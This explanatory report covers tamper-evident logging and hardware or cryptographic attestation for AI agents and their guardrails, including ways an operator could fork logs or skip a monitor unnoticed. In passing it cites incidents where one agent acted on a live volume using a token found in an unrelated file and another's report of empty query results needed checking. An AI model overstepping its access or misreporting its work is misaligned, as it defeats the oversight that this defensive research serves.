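All these tests start from a stored entry, so they are of little use if somebody has since changed it. The company that runs the purchasing agent also keeps its log. If the contract leaks and the supplier sues, the company has a motive to rewrite the log, and its administrators may control the hashes and signing key meant to expose such a change. The Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system that leaves out raw reasoning, is designed to make such rewriting detectable. The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python and has three parts. A recorder intercepts and logs the agent's tool calls, an anchorer regularly publishes a short fingerprint of the log where the company can't change it, and a verifier checks entries against the published fingerprints.

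Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the cryptography as standard, and some of it is more than thirty years old. They add a record format designed for agents, and they measure each layer's overhead and what it detects.

### What one event contains

An event is one step by the agent, such as a call to a tool or a request to another agent. It has eight fields. Here they are for the version of the email that the classifier and the reviewer both flagged:

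| Field | What it records | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed, with its arguments | Send this message, with the contract, to the law firm |
| Policy evaluation | Which guardrails checked the action, their verdicts, and the policy version | Classifier: deny. Reviewer: deny |
| Human approval | Whether a person approved, who, when, and what prompt that person saw | None |
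| Execution | The exact command that ran | None, because the system blocked the email |
| Effects | The result, change or error that followed | The gateway sent nothing |
| Context provenance | Sources the agent had read (with hashes), earlier tool outputs, and whether this was a test or live environment | Hash of the contract; live environment |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, tool wrappers and add-ons | Hash of the harness build |
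| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, the matching event in that agent's log, and the authority it passed on | None |

Several of these fields would have helped in the incidents described earlier. PocketOS's agent mistook a live volume for part of a test environment, and the context field records which environment an action ran in. The effects field holds what the database returned rather than the agent's description of it, so an investigator could have checked the Replit agent's claim about empty query results.

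For a layered safety system, the policy field matters most. The paper calls a monitor a "guardrail", and each verdict is allow, deny or escalate. An auditor could use this field to see which monitors checked the email and which objected. But the paper's description of the field includes no scores, thresholds or combining rule, and no status for a monitor that did not run. The auditor would see two denials but couldn't tell whether one would have been enough. The format fits Anthropic's two-stage classifier even less well, because that classifier bases refusals on a weighted sum of scores. A company could fix this by putting the fuller monitor entries from the earlier sample into the policy field, since the cryptography works on whatever the event contains.

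Putting everything into one event has two other weaknesses. The recorder can't complete the event until the effects are known, so separate start markers are still worth having. The company's own recorder also writes all eight fields, so if it logs the wrong classifier version, nothing else in the event will reveal the error.

### Fixing the bytes and chaining the records

A hash depends on exact bytes, and software can write the same event in different ways. One program might put the threshold before the score, and another might shorten 0.50 to 0.5. The hashes would then differ, and a verifier would wrongly report tampering. The recorder therefore converts every event to deterministic CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a format that fixes the order of the fields and the encoding of each number.

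The full content of an event is its payload. The recorder stores the payload separately and puts only its hash into a small event record, along with a sequence number, the time and the name of the tool. Each record also contains the hash of the record before it:

*prev*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a log has four records. The agent lists the supplier's files (E1), opens the contract (E2), tries to email it but is blocked (E3), and asks a manager for approval (E4). If an administrator changes E3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in E4. Updating that stored hash changes E4's hash, so the administrator also has to redo every later record. But at the prototype's speed of about 48 microseconds per event, a computer could rebuild 10,000 records in about half a second.

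A chain by itself therefore catches only careless tampering. To catch a careful administrator, the system needs something that the administrator can't recompute.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed chaining hashes in 1991 to date documents. Their method relied on other people seeing the hashes. Once enough people hold a later hash, nobody can rebuild the earlier records unnoticed. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used this method since 1995 and was still publishing its current hash in *The New York Times* in 2018.

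Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, used a secret key instead. They wanted to protect a log on a machine that an intruder might later take over. As an earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains, the machine attaches a code to each entry that only somebody with the current key *A*ⱼ can compute. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

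*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ)

Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot forge a code for entry 500. A separate, trusted machine holds the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log. The method is weaker against an operator who ran the logging machine from the start and could have saved every key before erasing it.

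The operator is the main suspect in a dispute about an AI agent. The Flight Recorder's chain has no secret key of this kind and relies on publication.

### A tree for short proofs

A company could publish only the latest hash in the chain, but checking one record against it would be slow. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that with an ordinary chain, proving that one event belonged to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, whereas their own method needed 3 kilobytes.

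It uses a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle had devised around 1980 for a different purpose. The Flight Recorder builds one for each epoch, a batch of events that usually numbers 100 in the paper's tests. With the four records above, the tree looks like this, where ‖ means joining two values end to end:

```
               M = H(ab ‖ cd)
              /              \
     ab = H(a ‖ b)       cd = H(c ‖ d)
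       /      \            /      \
    a=H(E1)  b=H(E2)    c=H(E3)  d=H(E4)
```

The value at the top, M, is the root. It depends on every record, so changing any of them changes it.

Now suppose an auditor already has M from a trustworthy source, and the company hands over E3, the record of the blocked email. The company also supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, d and ab. The auditor then:

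1. computes c = H(E3) from the record
2. computes cd = H(c ‖ d), using the first supplied hash
3. computes H(ab ‖ cd), using the second, and compares the result with M.

If the values match, E3 was in the tree when somebody computed M. The company can't adjust d or ab to make a false E3 fit, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of E1, E2 or E4. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so an epoch of 100 events needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

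When an epoch's size, such as 100, is not a power of two, the prototype repeats the last leaf to fill the gap, so E1, E2, E3 and E1, E2, E3, E3 have the same root. This ambiguity probably does no harm here, because the repeated sequence number would expose the copy. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, avoids the ambiguity by not copying leaves. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define a tree whose shape depends only on the number of entries.

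The Flight Recorder then links the epochs. If *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of epoch *t*, the epoch root is

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

The first epoch has no earlier root, so it uses a string of zeros instead. If somebody deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer fits the one before it.

Crosby and Wallach instead kept one tree for the whole log as it grew, and Certificate Transparency adopted essentially the same design. The log's operator can prove that the current version only adds to an earlier one. In the example, if the company had published ab after two records and M after four, it would only have to supply cd. Anyone could then check that H(ab ‖ cd) equals M, which shows that the first two records have not changed. With the Flight Recorder, a verifier connects two distant epochs by following all the roots between them.

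### Publishing the root

At the end of each epoch, the anchorer sends the epoch root and a pointer to the previous root to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independently run computers copy and check. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this step anchoring. The anchorer doesn't send any part of an event. A program of about 30 lines on the blockchain stores the root and pointer with the sender's identity, the epoch number and the time.

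To check E3, the auditor computes M as before, combines it with the previous epoch root, and compares the result with the value on the blockchain. The auditor doesn't have to trust the company or contact it again.

This closely resembles a plan that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). A company would chain its own accounting records and regularly send a summary value to a shared service, which would build trees from many such values and have the roots widely witnessed. They suggested publishing the roots in newspaper advertisements as a minimum, since libraries would keep the microfilm. To prepare for computers becoming fast enough to break the hash function, they also proposed time-stamping each document again, together with its old certificate, using a better function before the old one fails. Agent logs that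 a company has to keep for many years may need the same treatment.

Anchoring leaves identification and storage to the parties. The auditor must know which blockchain program and which sender belong to the company, so each recorder has to announce its identity, for example in a signed notice. Otherwise a dishonest company could anchor two histories under two identities and later reveal whichever one it preferred. Somebody must also keep the payloads. If the company loses the only copy, the published root still proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover the event's contents.

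### Edits, deletions and a second history

The researchers added the layers one at a time and attacked each version of the system. They used a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attacks that the verifier detected. No version raised a false alarm.

| Attack | Plain log, or structured fields only | With hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
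|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order of events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history (a fork) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions at one in ten of the tested positions, the end of the log, because no later record contains the last event's hash. The 90% detection rate depends on the choice of positions, since only one event in 10,000 lacks a successor. But that event is the newest, and someone covering up an accident that has just happened would probably want to change it. The Merkle tree can detect such a change because it keeps a hash of every event in a finished epoch, including the last.

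These edits and deletions left the later hashes and the trees unchanged. An attacker who also rebuilt the later hashes would have evaded detection by the chain at every position, and one who rebuilt the trees as well would have evaded both checks.

The fork test covers that more capable attacker. Suppose the company shows the supplier a log in which the reviewer blocked the email, and shows a regulator one in which the reviewer allowed it. The two logs are identical up to that point, and all their hashes are correct. Nobody who sees only one log can find anything wrong, because the hashes only show whether that log is internally consistent. In the test, a separate recorder produced the second history, and at all ten positions its epoch roots failed to match those the first recorder had already anchored. If the company tried to anchor the second history under the same identity, both versions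 would be public. The earlier one would take precedence, and the later one would be evidence of misconduct.

These results follow from the design, so all-or-nothing outcomes are expected. The researchers ran each tampering test once and assumed that the verifier had the anchored roots and, for events cut off the end of the log, a copy stored elsewhere.

### Searching for the right event

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether investigators could find what they needed. They planted failures in artificial logs, including a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take control of an agent. They then compared searches of the structured fields with a text search of a plain log.

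The text search for words such as "guardrail" returned 79 events, only one of which was the guardrail's evaluation of a destructive command. Its precision, the share of results that are correct, was 1/79, or 0.013. A search for the specific rule in the policy field returned only the correct event, for a precision of 1.0. On the question of whether another agent had requested the action, the text search returned all 13 delegation events, for a precision of 0.077, while the structured search again had a precision of 1.0.

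The version with structured fields and no hashes did just as well, so the cryptography contributed nothing to this result. A company that only wants faster investigations can adopt the eight fields alone. The comparison also favours the new format, because the researchers, as they acknowledge, wrote the questions themselves and compared it with a crude keyword search instead of a mature logging product.

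One of the questions was about the "causal chain" of the injection. The structured log gave the right sequence of events, but a sequence alone does not meet the earlier definition of causal faithfulness. The order of records can also mislead, because the recorder writes one record at a time and two tool calls that ran together appear one after the other. A tag marks them as simultaneous so that readers don't infer that the first led to the second.

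### What it costs

The paper's abstract gives the added delay as about 48 microseconds per event, but that is the total time to record an event with every layer switched on. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and the full system 47.6, so the protection added about 27. Each entry grew from 272 bytes to 512. At the end of each epoch, the recorder also has to build the tree and sign the anchoring transaction, which took about 30 milliseconds but could run in the background. None of these delays would be noticeable in the email example, where the reviewer alone took nearly three seconds.

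These timings come from artificial workloads on a single computer. When the researchers replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, the added delay was smaller (about 14 microseconds), but none of those events involved an approval or a request to another agent.

The cost of anchoring depends on the blockchain and on how often the company publishes. The table shows costs for 100,000 events at one per second. A layer-2 network is a cheaper system that bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

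| Events per epoch | Longest wait before publication | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computation for each transaction on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. If fees were ten times higher, the $2.30 would become $23, which is still cheap.

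The wait before publication matters more, because until the anchorer publishes an epoch, anyone who controls the computer can rewrite it and recalculate all the hashes. With 100-event epochs, an agent that makes only 100 tool calls a day would leave records exposed for up to a day. A company with such an agent should close epochs at fixed time intervals instead. Publishing once a minute on the layer-2 network would cost about $1,200 a year at the paper's assumed fees. An operator can also delay publication deliberately, so someone outside the company has to watch for missing roots.

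### Alternatives to a blockchain

Publishing outside the operator's control exposes a fork, and a blockchain is only one way to do it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare a blockchain with three alternatives but did not build or test those alternatives.

The simplest method is a signed digest. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes one for CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's Amazon cloud account. Every hour, CloudTrail creates a digest containing a hash of each new log file and the signature from the previous digest, then signs it with Amazon's private key. Customers don't have the key, so they can't alter the logs undetected. This is enough if everyone in a dispute trusts Amazon, but it doesn't help when Amazon is one of the parties.

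A timestamping authority signs a statement that data existed before a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out the standard protocol. A company that sends its epoch root to such an authority can't later invent a history and backdate it. But the authority stamps whatever it receives, so a company that prepares two histories at the same time can get valid stamps for both.

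A transparency log, as used in Certificate Transparency, is a public, append-only list that an operator maintains and anyone can check. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Crosby and Wallach had already pointed out that auditors must compare the hashes they receive, or the operator must publish them to everyone at once.

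Newer transparency logs use witnesses, which are independent servers. Each witness stores the last state of the log it signed and signs a new state only if it extends the old one. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, set up a public directory of encryption keys with three witnesses, any two of which must sign. Any two pairs out of three share at least one witness, so the operator can't get two conflicting histories signed unless a witness breaks this rule and signs both. If only 3 of 10 witnesses had to sign, the operator could get each history signed by a separate group. Valsorda's witnesses added less than a second to each update. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* reports 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, and stresses that witnesses do not check whether the entries are true.

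| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | What exposes two histories |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | Recipients compare what they received |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Nothing, if the operator stamps both at once |
| Transparency log | The log operator, or enough of its witnesses | Witnesses refuse to sign, or auditors compare |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running and does not reverse its entries | Both are public, if the recorder's identity is known |

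Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain works for parties who have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. That is right about the choice of intermediary, but the parties still need to know the recorder's identity beforehand. The researchers recommend simpler methods for other cases. For an internal audit, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. For two companies with an agreed auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

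Most layered safety systems probably belong in the second group. In the email example, the company already has contracts with the classifier vendor, the AI developer and the hosting firm, and they could name a log in any of those contracts. A blockchain is more attractive if the company expects disputes with strangers, such as the operators of other agents that contact its own. Even then, a court may prefer other evidence, such as a "qualified" electronic time stamp, which EU law presumes gives the right time. EU law also recognises qualified electronic ledgers, but Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) shows that one or more qualified trust service providers must create and manage them. A blockchain that anyone can help run would have trouble meeting that condition.

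Schneier and Kelsey described another option that takes little extra work, in which separate machines copy each other's latest hash into their own logs. The orchestrator could include its current hash with every message it sends to the mail gateway. The company could then rewrite the orchestrator's log undetected only if the hosting firm also rewrote the gateway's log.

### Showing one event and erasing another

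A log of an agent's emails contains prices, names and other confidential material, so the company will not want to give an auditor all of it. The recorder can encrypt each payload with its own key. It derives the keys in two steps from one master secret, using a standard function called HKDF:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(*master*, epoch *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, event *i*)

If an auditor wants to see three events out of a thousand, the company hands over three event keys. The auditor decrypts those payloads, checks that each one matches the hash in its event record, and follows the inclusion proof to the published root. The three keys don't reveal the epoch key or the keys to other events. Schneier and Kelsey's log also had a separate key for each entry, so an outsider could read selected entries without being able to change them.

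The company chooses what to disclose, so it could show only harmless events. But the tool name and time in each event record are not encrypted, so an auditor can count the `send_email` events in the relevant week and ask for the keys to all of them.

The protection works only while the audit is cooperative, because anyone who obtains an epoch key, perhaps through a court order, can derive the key to every event in that epoch.

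The same arrangement offers a way to erase personal data from a log that nobody is supposed to change. If the company destroys the key to a payload, the payload becomes unreadable but all the hashes still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the company must also destroy or replace the epoch key, because anyone who has it can derive the event key again. By the same reasoning, the master secret is a problem too, since it generates every epoch key. To erase one email, the company would have to save the keys for everything it wants to keep and then destroy both the epoch key and the master secret.

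Even after erasure, the event record shows that the agent sent an email at a certain time. The payload's hash also remains, so someone could identify a short, predictable message by guessing its text and checking the guess against the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this kind of erasure satisfies European data protection law.

### Events that never reach the recorder

The recorder protects only what it receives, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim for completeness. The chain of epoch roots would reveal a missing epoch but not an event that somebody kept out of an epoch from the start.

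Hashing and publishing roots doesn't make entries more reliable once an intruder controls the computer that writes them. Schneier and Kelsey observed that the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. Suppose an intruder takes over the company's server at nine o'clock and makes the recorder log "allow" for a reviewer that never ran. The recorder will hash that entry and publish its root like any other. An auditor can rely on the roots published before nine, but needs other evidence to determine when the intrusion began.

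Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adding hardware attestation to the gateway for tool calls, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. They leave this to future work, but another group has built something similar for a single guardrail.

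## Proof-of-Guardrail: hardware evidence that a check was executed

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users check whether a single monitor, or guardrail, ran. It is meant for people who use a stranger's agent, such as a Telegram bot that answers questions about money. The developer advertises a guardrail, but the user sees only the reply and can't tell whether the developer misconfigured the guardrail, swapped it for a weaker version or left it out.

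Publishing the whole agent would settle whether the check ran, but the developer may regard its prompts as a trade secret. Jin and colleagues also doubt that agents working across many platforms could find an auditor whom everyone trusts. A receipt signed by the developer doesn't help either, because it comes from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. Jin and colleagues have the hardware platform sign instead.

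### From a measured program to a signed reply

A trusted execution environment, such as an enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, so even the person who runs the machine can't read or alter what happens inside. Phones use this technology to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent it out. Remote attestation lets a distant user check which program an enclave is running.

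The system has three parts: the public guardrail *g*, the developer's private agent *A*, and a public program *f* that contains *g* and controls everything going into and out of *A*. It works as follows:

1. The developer loads *f* into an enclave. The platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement *m*.
2. The developer then loads *A*. Because *A* arrives after the measurement, *m* reveals nothing about it.
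3. A user sends a request *x*. The program *f* runs the agent, applies *g* to its outputs and any tool calls, and produces a reply *r*.
4. *f* computes *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), a hash of the request and reply together, and asks the platform for an attestation.
5. The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d*, using a key that the developer doesn't have.
6. The user checks that the signature traces back to the platform's published certificate, that *m* matches the measurement of the published source code, and that *d* matches the request and reply. None of this requires contacting the developer again.

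Jin and colleagues implemented Proof-of-Guardrail on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Their *f* is an image of a small Linux system. When it starts, it restricts the network so that the agent can reach a language model only through a local server, which it also launches. The server forwards requests to GPT-5.1 and applies the guardrail to whatever passes through.

A valid document establishes that an enclave on Amazon's platform was running exactly *f*, and that *f* committed to this request and reply. A reader infers from the source code of *f* that *g* ran, because *f* releases no reply without calling *g*. A bug in *f* could therefore make that inference false while every check in step 6 still passes. Jin and colleagues are particularly concerned about an agent that can run commands inside the enclave, since nobody has measured the agent. They suggest letting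 developers load only text prompts at that stage.

The document also leaves out the guardrail's verdict. If the company in the email example used this system, an auditor could establish that the leak classifier had run, but not that it had scored the message 0.62.

The Telegram version proves somewhat less, because the agent itself requests the attestation through a tool call and *d* covers only the reply. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token, and the agent advises against it. The attestation ties that advice to the guardrail but not to the question. Each attestation also covers only one reply, so a developer could run an unguarded copy of the agent for users who never ask for proof.

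### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials confirm that the software makes the right comparisons. They did not test the harder cases, in which someone attacks the enclave's hardware or the agent interferes with *f* from inside.

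The delays were noticeable but tolerable for a chatbot:

| Task | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply, same requests | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply, same requests | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and network proxies. But the times varied widely between requests, and all model calls went to outside services, so those services may account for some of the slowdown.

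The enclave cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. A Nitro enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its entire system in memory. The larger machine still costs only about $140 a month, excluding the cost of the guardrail's model, which ran on someone else's computer.

### A guardrail that ran and was wrong

Llama Guard 3 is a model with 8 billion parameters that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On the test conversations, its recall for unsafe content was 0.54, meaning that it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless. The usual combined score is

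F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56

The fact checker did better, with an F1 of 0.76 for false statements. If Llama Guard missed an unsafe reply, the attestation for that reply would still be valid, so Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

The guardrail must also be public so that users know what measurement to expect. This lets a hostile developer study it for weaknesses, and Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly. A company that wants to keep its classifier secret could instead show the code to an auditor, who would publish the expected measurement. Users would then have to trust the auditor, which the design was meant to avoid.

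### The model outside the enclave

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The program *f* sent the text to OpenRouter, an outside service, which returned the verdict. The measurement therefore covers the code that made the call but not the model that answered it. *f* can require a particular certificate from the server to confirm that the answer came from the right service, but this doesn't show that the service used the full model instead of a smaller or more heavily compressed one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust the service.

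This is a large gap for an auditor, because the verdict is what matters. The reviewer in the email example is also rented, so attesting the orchestrator would prove only that it had requested a review.

To close the gap, the company hosting the model would have to run it in an attested environment, which in practice usually means running it on a graphics processor (GPU). Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode for this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks two signed reports, one for the virtual machine on the main processor and one for the GPU.

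Those reports identify the hardware and the software loaded at startup, but a record also needs to identify the weights and the particular verdict. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at startup. For each inference, the enclave then signs a hash of the system prompt, the input, the signed measurement of the weights and the output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a similar design to a model that scores grant applications, which is close to the email reviewer's job. Its signed packet includes the model's scores, its written justifications and a timestamp from an outside authority. The signature would prove that the model wrote those justifications, but not that they explain the scores.

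The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the setup. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured a loss of 1–3% in throughput on well-configured B200 GPUs and 30–40% with standard software. They did not measure the overhead of attestation itself. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on the older H100 and reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%. They calculated these gaps as a percentage of confidential throughput. As a percentage of normal throughput, the drops were 15.0% and 17.5%. The H100 also protects less than the next generation because it does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

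Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that the main commercial model interfaces did not offer attested inference, although the hardware was ready. It estimated that providers could meet a regulatory requirement to offer it within two or three years. Even then, everyone would have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and assume that nobody had found a way to attack the hardware physically.

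### Proofs that do not depend on trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. The provider then expresses the model's computation as equations over whole numbers and proves that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

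The difficulty is that proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described the second system, which uses similar methods but does not completely hide the weights.

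| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
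| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Both are far above the 1–40% for confidential GPUs. Solberg prices a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A company that reviewed 10,000 emails of that length a day would pay $640 a day for proofs, compared with roughly $15 to run the reviewer.

Sable would also leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, though this doesn't matter if the weights are already public. Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, and the choice of version can matter. Sable's version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a text sample. A company would therefore need to use the whole-number version as its actual monitor and test its accuracy again. In return, the same input would give exactly the same score on every rerun,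 unlike with ordinary language-model software.

Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text. That would be little use for a long reply, but it might be enough for a monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe". This is an inference, and the contract in the email example could well be longer than the 1,024 tokens in FlashProve's tests.

A proof of this kind doesn't show when the computation ran. Song makes this point about *FlashProve-Next*, whose proofs show that the provider has a valid trace of the computation but not which machine ran it. A company could skip the reviewer on Monday, run it on Friday when an auditor asks, and produce a valid proof. If the company had to publish a hash of the reviewer's exact score before the email went out, it could skip the review only by guessing the score. The company could then limit its proofs to the decisions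 an auditor picked, and a hundred Sable proofs would cost $6.40. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement for safety monitors, but it is probably the cheapest way to use these proofs.

An auditor may not need a complete proof for an open-weight monitor such as Llama Guard. Song acknowledges that reruns and fingerprints of a model's internal activity work well when the verifier has the weights, the full input and the random seed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops another low-compute check, in which the client follows a random path back through the network and tests whether the recorded activity fits the known weights.

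### Attesting a stack of monitors

Jin and colleagues tested one guardrail at a time. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the closest system to an attested orchestrator, which is built on confidential processors and GPUs. Omega's orchestrator runs at a higher privilege level than the agents, so an agent can't change it. The agents have no direct network access, and the orchestrator checks every tool call and every message between agents against written policies. It records each decision in a tamper-evident log. The attestation covers the orchestrator, the agent's code, the models, the user's input and the result.

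This comes close to what the email example needs, but Omega's policies are fixed rules about which tools and agents an agent may contact, and its published design does not combine scores from several classifiers and reviewers. What follows is therefore inference from systems that each cover part of the problem.

The orchestrator would have to commit to every verdict as well as to the request and the result. For each monitor *i*, it could compute

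*e*ᵢ = *H*(monitor, version, input hash, status, score, threshold, verdict)

and then put all of these into the value that the platform signs:

*d* = *H*(*x*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, outcome, *r*)

If the combining rule is part of the orchestrator's code, the measurement already covers it and it needs no separate entry. In Jin and colleagues' design, an attestation accompanies a reply, but a blocked email leaves nothing to attach one to. An orchestrator would have to attest blocks as well, or the record would contain only the emails that passed.

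Attesting the orchestrator doesn't verify how other companies produced their verdicts. The classifier vendor and the AI developer would each need its own enclave and would sign its own verdicts, as each module does in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. The orchestrator would check those signatures before applying the combining rule. If the vendor had no confidential hardware, the record should mark its verdict as unattested. Each attestation takes roughly 100 milliseconds, so a few would add little to a review that takes nearly three seconds.

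### Holding back the output until its record exists

Attestation alone does not make a log complete. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes a design in which the hardware shows which code is running and a separate ledger records what that code did. The ledger can still miss an email if the software crashes after sending it but before logging it.

As one remedy, *TAMPER-PROOF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) DECISION CHAINS*, by Kulkarni, D K and Priya R, proposes releasing each output only after the system has created a record of it and given that record a place in the sequence. The system anchors records in batches afterwards, so an email would not have to wait for the next publication. The abstract describes a design and reports no measurements.

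In the email example, the mail gateway would enforce this by refusing any message that arrived without a signed record. Each check takes 5 milliseconds, so the gateway could verify every record. Losing a record would then stop the email from being sent, which somebody would probably notice, rather than let it go out unrecorded. The company could still delete records later, before they are anchored. Omega's log numbers each entry from a counter that only goes up, which guards against someone restoring an old copy of the log. A gap in such numbers would also reveal a deletion.

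The rule works only if the gateway is the agent's sole route to the outside. PocketOS's agent found a working token in an unrelated file. An agent that found a password for another mail server in the same way could send the contract without any record. A record written in advance shows only that the orchestrator approved the email, so the gateway has to add its own entry after sending the message.

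The main practical drawback is that no mail can be sent when the log fails. Companies will be tempted to let messages through anyway, which would let anyone send an unrecorded message by making the log fail. It would be safer to decide beforehand which actions can go ahead without a record, and sending a supplier's contract to an outside firm should not be one of them.

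## The Hearsay benchmark: checking an agent's log against an independent one

The mail gateway's entry is useful to an auditor because the orchestrator doesn't write it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second, independent record adds when the system under investigation is a coding agent. The title refers to the legal rule that a party usually can't prove something by producing its own earlier statement about it. A harness's log is much like such a statement when the dispute is about the harness or the company running it.

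The researchers ran five open-source harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, which gave 140 records. Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 5 drove the agents in these runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 drove them in later ones. A sandbox separately recorded processes, file changes and traffic with the model, which gave the researchers an independent record to check each harness's log against.

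### One writer in all sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In every one, only the harness writes the record. None keeps a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three have an append-only audit log, but readers still have to take it on trust. They also scored each framework from 0 to 4, where 1 means an append-only record with a single writer and 2 means the record also has a second writer outside the framework. Two frameworks scored 1. The other fourteen scored 0 because they either keep no durable record or rewrite and delete their records in normal operation.

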